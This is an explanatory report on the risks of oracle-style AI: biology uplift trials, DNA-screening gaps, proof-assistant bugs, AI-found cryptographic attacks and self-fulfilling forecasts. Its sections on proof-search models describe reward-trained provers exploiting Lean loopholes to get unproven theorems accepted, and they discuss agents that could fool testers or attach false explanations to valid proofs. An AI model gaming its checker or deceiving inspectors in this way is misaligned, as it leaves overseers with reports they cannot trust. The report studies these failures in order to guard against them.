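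In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, so Hanson's first objection counts more against people who think the world is already becoming vulnerable. His second applies to Bostrom directly, because the proposed remedy is far more policing and global governance. A tyrant could do great damage with those powers, and the hypothesis that would justify them is hard to test, because a long period without catastrophe could mean either that there is no black ball or that nobody has drawn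 it yet.

### AI models in biology

Researchers have measured whether answers from AI make harm easier most directly in biology. Some of the models involved are similar to the oracles in this report. A protein design model, for example, takes a description of a protein and returns sequences that might work similarly. To make a protein from one of these sequences, most laboratories order the matching DNA from a company, and many companies use software to check orders for dangerous sequences.

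Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested that software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used freely available design models to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, and found that screening tools could not reliably detect them. They then developed and deployed patches. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that the patched tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. The designs existed only on computers, and as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes, the researchers did not show that any of them would be dangerous. The study is good evidence that the screening had a weakness, but not that anyone could have used it to make a weapon.

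A US policy of 5 November 2026 now requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover buyers without federal funding.

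A dangerous design is of little use to someone who cannot work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

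Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected many more, and they calculate that with so few, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with models did somewhat better on most of the tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and users, but a modest one remains plausible.

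Language models helped far more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on difficult biology questions as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

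One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires practical skill that people can't get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records of Hong's trial and found another, which is that some participants started with materials that could not work. In one task, participants chose materials and a method on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per cent, although people who planned well may also have been better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong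 advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger effect.

### Do only the users create the risk?

One could argue that the risk lies entirely with the people who use a theory. The same equations describe a reactor and a warhead, and President Truman, not a physicist, decided to use the bomb. When Bostrom wrote in 2019, the basic physics had been public for decades, yet only nine states had nuclear weapons and nobody had used one in war since 1945. A similar argument could be made about the mathematics behind encryption, which protects both banks and criminals.

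But that record is due in large part to the cost of plutonium and enriched uranium. In Bostrom's battery-and-glass world, many more cities are destroyed even though people are no worse than they are in ours.

People who disagree about this are often talking about two different things, blame and danger. Someone who poisons a neighbour may deserve all the blame, but a shop that sells the poison to anyone who asks still increases the number of poisonings. How much an answer adds to the danger depends on what else a person would need to cause harm. Fission results alone were not enough to build a bomb, and in 2025 good answers about biology rarely got a novice through the laboratory work. The same answers will be more dangerous if the other obstacles become easier to overcome.

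Theories and models also prevent harm. The law that helps gunners aim lets astronomers work out, often decades ahead, whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, which leaves time to try to deflect it or to move people out of its path. Nuclear physics made the bomb possible, but it also allowed Teller's colleagues to check whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Wittmann and colleagues needed protein design models to find the gap in DNA screening before someone else did. The harms and benefits are hard to compare, because a prevented disaster leaves no death toll and a single catastrophe could outweigh everything else. Once a theory is public, anyone can use it for anything, but an oracle's operators can let it answer questions about asteroids and have it refuse questions about making a virus more deadly.

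### Errors that nobody aimed

A theory's errors can do damage, but they are not aimed at anything. If a theory is wrong about one case in fifty, an inspector who tests a thousand cases at random will find about twenty errors, which gives a fair idea of how often the theory fails elsewhere. An agent that wanted to mislead the inspector, and could tell which cases were tests, might get all thousand right and make its errors where they served its purpose, so its test results would reveal very little about how often it fails elsewhere.

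A theory also doesn't adapt to countermeasures. Once scientists knew what the second kind of lithium did, they could include it in later calculations, and doing so didn't change how lithium behaves. (Forecasts about people are different, because people can react to them.) The protein design models did not change when companies patched their screening software, whereas an agent trying to get a dangerous order past the software would have looked for designs that the patches missed.

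This makes a theory's errors easier to find and correct, but it does not make them independent of one another. If ten teams had calculated Castle Bravo's yield and all left out the same reaction, their agreement would not have made the result more reliable. People can also exploit errors that a theory or model makes by accident. Someone could use a design model to search for sequences that the screening software gets wrong, and search again after each patch. The companies would then face an opponent that adapts, even though neither the design model nor the software has a goal.

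## What can go wrong with a system that only does mathematics?

A system that only does mathematics is probably the best candidate for a safe oracle. Its users do not have to trust it, because everything that makes a proof right or wrong is on the page, and they can check it completely before they rely on it. The designers of Castle Bravo, by contrast, could not fully test their calculation without setting off the bomb. The system also cannot make an answer true or false by influencing people, since 91 is 7 times 13 whatever anyone does with that fact.

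### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Human referees miss errors, especially in long proofs. A proof assistant combines a proof checker with tools for writing the proofs that it checks. One of the best known is Lean, and this is a complete theorem in it, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. For any two statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. The second line is the **proof object**, a piece of data that contains the whole argument. In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair made up of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. The proof object here is a new pair with the two halves of h swapped.

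The **kernel** is the small part of Lean that checks proof objects. It determines that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so the new pair proves "q and p". This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had left the two halves in their original order, the pair would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it, even though the theorem is obviously true.

The proof object for a research theorem can be enormous, so people rarely write one out. They use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and build the object. The kernel checks the object the same way even if a tactic has bugs or a neural network wrote the entire file. A mathematician who relies on the result has to trust the kernel, the axioms and definitions, and the wording of the statement, but not whoever found the proof.

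### Errors in the software

Scientists and engineers more often use computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas but usually return an answer without a proof. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) call these systems primitive "domain-specific oracles", meaning components that answer questions in one field. Sarma and Hay chose these systems as a model for studying oracle safety because they expected question-answering programs based on ordinary language to change too much to be worth analysing.

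In one example, a computer algebra system returned x = 1 as the solution of an equation that is undefined at that point. The equation (x − 1)² / (x − 1) = 0 shows how this can happen. If the program first simplifies the left side to x − 1, it finds the solution x = 1. But putting 1 into the original equation gives 0/0, so the equation has no solution. In another example, a system gave the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1). That is correct for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the right answer is the natural logarithm of x.

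Sarma and Hay trace such errors to the way these systems are built. Each system looks like a single program but is a large collection of algorithms, and the one that simplifies an expression may not track conditions needed by the one that solves it. An error early in a long calculation can spread to everything after it. Sarma and Hay also worry that a more general AI with a goal could exploit known flaws in a mathematical component that has none, and so give its users wrong answers that are hard to check.

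One remedy is to build the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which then proves each simplification correct. A prototype called HOLCAS does this. But existing algebra systems took many hundreds of person-years to build, and someone would have to redo much of that work. An easier option is to have a proof checker examine the results, since checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one.

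Proof checkers have bugs too, and the worst are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a false statement. Accepting one false statement makes every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean announced a fix for another, which Ramana Kumar had discovered. Exploiting either bug required a malicious program that runs while Lean processes a file, so a mathematician is unlikely to have triggered one by accident.

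Lean's users can protect themselves by running a second checker that other people wrote. The one they recommend, nanoda, did not have the bug Kumar found in Lean. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and a different one in nanoda. Two checkers with unrelated flaws protect well against honest mistakes, but rather less well against someone looking for flaws in both.

Some bugs are outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of strings of text.

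### A theorem that does not mean what its author intended

Even a perfect kernel only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no information about what the author meant by it. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it formally as:

*For every even n greater than 2, there are numbers p and q such that if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n.*

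This looks about right but is trivially true. In logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. So for any n, we can choose p = 4 and q = 4. Since neither is prime, the condition holds whether or not p + q = n. The kernel would correctly accept this one-line proof, because the statement is a theorem. The author should have written "p and q are both prime *and* p + q = n".

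Definitions can cause the same trouble. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that users don't have to prove at every step that a denominator is not zero. A theorem about a fraction may therefore cover cases that a reader would assume it excludes. Specialists make such mistakes too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents defective statements in the problem sets researchers use to test AI provers.

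This matters more when people use proofs to certify machinery. Sarma and Hay note that engineers mostly use proof assistants to verify critical software and computer chips. Suppose engineers prove that a valve opens whenever the pressure is above the limit, but the proof defines "pressure" as the reading from a sensor. If the sensor fails, the valve can stay shut and the boiler can explode, even though the proof is still valid.

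### Programs that search for proofs

The kernel checks proofs, but language models increasingly find them, and these models differ from the kernel in most of the ways that matter for safety. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every file, whereas developers often train a proof-finding model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time Lean accepts its output. This training favours anything that gets a file accepted, whether or not the theorem is true.

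An early example comes from *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (Zhu, 2025), a discussion among Lean users in which Thomas Zhu reported that three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published solutions were wrong. The solutions used a command called "apply?", which normally suggests possible next steps. In an old version of Lean, it could suppress the error message that should have appeared. Lean then reported no problem with the file, although it had never recorded the theorem as proved. Zhu thought the model had come across the bug by generating a very large number of attempts.

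Kim Morrison replied that this was a bad user interface bug, but not a soundness bug. The kernel had not accepted anything false, and nobody could have used the supposed theorem in another proof. DeepSeek would have caught the error if it had checked that the theorem was in Lean's records. Morrison was defending the kernel, but people who rely on the whole system have less reason to be reassured, because DeepSeek had used Lean to grade the proofs and published wrong ones.

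Other provers have found more ways to cheat. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine kinds of trick used by one reward-trained prover, all of which produce files that Lean accepts even though they don't prove the original problem. Its developers now compare the structure of each submitted file with that of the problem, to make sure the model hasn't altered what it was supposed to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also warns about a command that proves a statement by compiling and running a program. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements. The paper recommends strict checks during training as well as afterwards, because provers can be expected to exploit any loophole that earns them reward.

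If the kernel is sound and people have carefully checked the statement to be proved, even a deceptive prover could only give its users true theorems. Few other uses of AI offer protection this strong, but it covers only the formal theorem. The prover could still withhold a proof, or mislead people by attaching a false explanation to a valid proof, since they mostly read the explanation.

### AI-written mathematics in 2026

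In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time, and the model's answer was that they can. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI published a paper in English and a proof in Lean.

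The paper and the Lean code do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. For example, one lemma in the original paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. When they asked another OpenAI model about this lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

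They show how a mismatch can arise with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

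Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the Navier-Stokes paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the main theorem still holds. But a mathematician who uses a lemma from the paper elsewhere may be relying on something that no kernel has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about methods that work for every possible text, so people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

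On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and said that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The company had been more cautious earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a small set of results that its staff had helped to formalise, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

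Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Mint, revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel would catch a wrong sign immediately, but only in a formalised proof.

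By late November, nobody had checked the whole collection. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority of results, which have no Lean proofs, and also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop.

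Readers also can't check a proof that they can't see. Hindustan Times reports that in late October OpenAI claimed to have a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A proof should let people verify a result without trusting whoever produced it, but for now everyone else has to trust OpenAI and the committee.

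### Correct results that help attackers

A mathematical answer can also be dangerous because it is correct. The usual example is RSA, a widely used encryption method that depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number.

To set up RSA, a recipient chooses two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, divides by 33, and recovers the original 4 as the remainder.

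The secret exponent is calculated from the primes. Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying the results gives 2 × 10 = 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the secret exponent and read the message. Real keys commonly use a product of about 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a realistic time. But nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. If an oracle found one, the method would be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, and an attacker could check its results by multiplying the factors.

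Restricting the oracle's answers would not help much. Sarma and Hay list several safety measures, including letting an oracle answer only yes or no. An attacker trying to factor a 600-digit key could still ask whether it has a factor between 2 and some limit, and move the limit after each answer to halve the remaining range. About a thousand questions would be enough to find a factor. The operators could refuse questions about factoring, but an attacker can translate a factoring problem into a logic puzzle that does not mention factors.

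An AI has weakened one cryptographic scheme, though none is publicly known to have broken RSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for schemes meant to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Its security rests on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

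The same model also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the attack needs so much data that nobody could carry it out. Anthropic says that neither result affects any system in use, and that larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. The model used tools and worked with a team of copies of itself, so it was not an oracle. But an attacker would need a piece of mathematics from it, and a system that only answered questions could supply that too.

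Anthropic could test the HAWK attack by running it. The AES attack was too big to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Attackers have the same reasons as mathematicians to prefer results that are easy to check, so formal proofs make both useful and harmful results more dependable.

A correct theorem may still be of no practical use to an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly a computer can solve certain logic problems as they get larger. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI has formalised the argument in Lean and that three specialists will lead an independent review. It also notes that a disproof would not automatically provide faster algorithms for practical problems. Similarly, a proof that a fast factoring method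 exists would not decrypt anything until someone had found the method and could run it.

Attacks of this kind also help defenders. The purpose of the competition that HAWK had entered is to find weaknesses before anyone uses a scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July. Keeping the result quiet for a few weeks was easy because no one depended on HAWK. If a model found a fast way to factor large numbers, companies and governments would have to replace RSA in a huge number of systems, and anyone who had stored old RSA-encrypted messages could still read them afterwards.

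## How can an accurate prediction cause harm?

If a respected forecaster publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, the forecast may well make the failure more likely. Depositors who read it withdraw their money, and the bank cannot pay everyone at once because it has lent most of the money out. A prediction is **performative** if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Eclipse forecasts are not performative, because they cannot affect the eclipse. The bank's forecaster can be a program with no goals, because the damage comes from how people respond to the forecast.

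People's response to a forecast can also make it wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the response makes the forecast more likely to come true. A bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely.

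### A bank with three correct forecasts

Suppose that when a forecaster publishes a probability q that a bank will fail this year, the true probability becomes

f(q) = 0.05 + 2.7q² − 1.8q³

The 0.05 is the risk from bad loans, which remains even if the forecaster predicts a zero chance of failure. The other terms describe how depositors respond to the forecast. They mostly ignore a low one and respond strongly to one near the middle of the range.

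| Published probability | True probability once published |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 75.6% |
| 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 95% |

A forecast is **self-consistent**, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that q = f(q). This bank has three such forecasts, at about 5.9, 50 and 94.1 per cent. If the forecaster publishes 5.9 per cent, nearly everyone stays calm and the bank probably survives. If the forecaster publishes 94.1 per cent, there is a run and the bank probably fails. Both forecasts are correct, and the bank's loans are the same either way.

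A good record doesn't help to choose between the two forecasts. Over many banks like this one, about 94 in every 100 would fail after a forecast of 94.1 per cent, as predicted. The logarithmic loss used to train predictors doesn't help either, because its average is about 0.22 for both. The loss is higher for the forecast of 50 per cent, at 0.69, only because that forecast leaves the result as uncertain as a coin toss.

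The middle forecast is also unstable. Suppose the forecaster starts at 40 per cent, finds that 36.7 per cent of such banks fail, and publishes that figure the next year. The true figure then drops to 32.4 per cent, and repeated corrections eventually bring it down to 5.9 per cent. From a start of 60 per cent, the same procedure leads to 63.3, then 67.6, and eventually 94.1 per cent. The forecaster is only correcting errors, but whether few or most of the banks end up failing depends on whether the first forecast was below or above 50 per cent.

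This happens because the slope of f at the two outer points is 0.3, so a small error in one forecast produces an error only 0.3 times as large in the next forecast. At 50 per cent the slope is 1.35, so small errors grow.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of feedback made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Two responses appeared in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered price forecasts. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can help the leading candidate if voters join the winning side, or the trailing one if they sympathise with the underdog.

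Both papers proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome has a limited range and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A square graph shows why, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of outcomes starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

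If a small change in a forecast can abruptly change the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that works like a traffic warning. When the published probability of a jam is one-half or more, every driver avoids the road and there is no jam. Otherwise, they all take the road and cause one. A forecaster who learns from each day's result will publish 1, then 0, then 1 again, and be wrong every day.

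The 1954 result also doesn't help anyone find the forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. So Morgenstern was wrong that feedback always defeats a forecast, but his pessimism was reasonable for a forecaster who knows little about the audience.

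Palacio-Vera separates people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding traffic, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. In his model, when everyone imitates everyone else and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. The forecast creates the expectation that everyone acts on. Such a forecaster needs no special knowledge about the bank, so a record of correct predictions is rather weak evidence of expertise.

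### Retraining a model on its own effects

Developers usually retrain a model on newer data when it becomes inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues asked when retraining works if using the model changes the data. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model, and define three properties.

- **Sensitivity** measures how strongly the world responds to the model. D is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance never shifts the distribution by more than ε times that distance. For a yes-or-no event, the shift is simply the change in its probability.
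- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that result from its own use.

They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and β is a maximum for how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one-half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

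For a single forecast graded by its squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The bank does not meet it, because its response curve has a slope of 1.35 at its steepest. Retraining still settles on a forecast from almost any starting point, but the theorem does not guarantee this, and the starting point affects which forecast it reaches. If depositors reacted half as strongly, f(q) would be 0.05 + 1.35q² − 0.9q³, with a steepest slope of 0.675. The only self-consistent forecast would then be about 5.4 per cent, and a forecast of collapse could no longer come true because people believed it. Deposit insurance weakens depositors' reactions in this way, because people whose savings are safe have less reason to withdraw them.

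Real predictive models are often more complex than a one-number forecast. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, researchers have extended the convergence results to neural networks and developed versions that retrain more cautiously to avoid large jumps. But a stable model is only one that retraining no longer changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give its developers a reason to doubt it. For example, a bank forecaster who has settled on 94.1 per cent sees only banks that fail about as often as predicted.

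A stable model need not be optimal either. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the bias of a coin depends partly on the forecast. If a forecast of p makes the true probability of heads 0.6 + 0.2p, the stable forecast is 0.75, which is exactly right once published and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 is wrong, because the true probability is then 0.767, but its average squared error is only 0.1833 because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour a forecast that is not self-consistent, a problem discussed in the next section.

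Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to the sensitivity ε, which measures how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. When ε is zero, as for the eclipse, both are the model that ordinary training would find. When ε is large, the two models can be far apart. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) developed methods that look for the optimal model directly.

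### Checking a forecast before publishing it

Retraining finds a stable forecast by publishing wrong ones and seeing what happens, which is a bad way to learn about bank runs. LawZero's proposal for the Scientist AI is to work out the reaction in advance. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, require a published forecast q of an event y, given background information x, to satisfy a consistency constraint:

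q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the predictor, and "do" is a symbol from the theory of causation for an action someone takes, rather than a fact someone observes. If a careful forecaster publishes 90 per cent, the number is evidence that the bank already had bad loans. If someone sets the published number to 90 per cent as an experiment, it is not evidence about the loans, but depositors will still rush to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat its own published answers as actions, so that publishing an answer can change its estimates of the future but not of the past.

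Under this design, the question "how likely is failure if we publish q?" has one answer for any particular q. If the predictor understands depositors well enough, asking this for many values of q would trace out the whole curve f and reveal all three self-consistent forecasts before anyone publishes one. If no forecast satisfies the constraint, as with the traffic warning, the system can publish one that comes close. If several do, the constraint doesn't determine which to publish. In the Scientist AI, the surrounding code chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

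The constraint therefore rules out a forecast that publication would make false, but the forecast of 94.1 per cent satisfies it perfectly.

### A medical model that scores well and harms patients

Doctors use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and some hospitals decide on treatment based on whether the prediction is above a threshold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can harm patients even when the model is accurate and everyone means well.

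Their example concerns radiotherapy for people near the end of life with cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise a hospital to give less of it. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Using past records, its researchers build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy does not help.

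The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learns survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. Once the hospital follows the model and stops treating the fast-growing group, 20 more people die within six months.

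Researchers often judge such models by **discrimination**, which is how well the predictions separate patients who survive from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the numbers above, the AUC rose from 0.60 before the hospital used the model to 0.71 afterwards. It rose because the patients with the worse outlook are now doing even worse, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

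A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is saving lives because its AUC has fallen. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks, and doctors give a preventive drug to 100 high-risk patients, which lowers their rate from 30 to 15 per cent. Another 100 low-risk patients stay at 10 per cent. The drug has prevented 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer together.

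van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the AUC means in a simple setting, in which the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody, and the model divides patients into two groups and so changes the treatment of one of them.

| Event predicted, and who gets treated under the model | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
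| Survival; patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Heart attack; patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the heart drug in the last. The table leaves out a model's accuracy on past data because it has no bearing on whether the new policy helps. The table covers only two groups and yes-or-no treatments, and real hospitals rarely have such a simple history. But in simulations, the same problem arose without extreme treatment effects, including when the treatment helped patients on average.

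Researchers can also judge a model by its **calibration**. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent do survive. A calibration check would reveal the radiotherapy model's error, because the model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent now do. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and a hospital that found the error might wrongly conclude that the model was out of date.

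In a preprint of the same paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved that, in their simple setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if, for each group of patients, either doctors kept the treatment the same or the treatment made no difference. In that setting, a model that stays calibrated has therefore neither harmed nor helped patients.

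Retraining makes the harm harder to see. If the hospital updates the radiotherapy model on its new records, the model will predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and doctors will keep withholding radiotherapy from them. The updated model will be extremely well calibrated, because it doesn't change how patients are treated. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable, but the 20 extra deaths are now part of the baseline. The records can't show how these patients would have fared with radiotherapy, because none of them gets it.

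*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a similar case, in which a model is used to decide who can have ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors might reasonably withhold it from patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, and the model might put people who have had a stem-cell transplant in that group. Without ECMO, their survival rate may fall, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the technology later improved enough to save them, nobody would find out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from.

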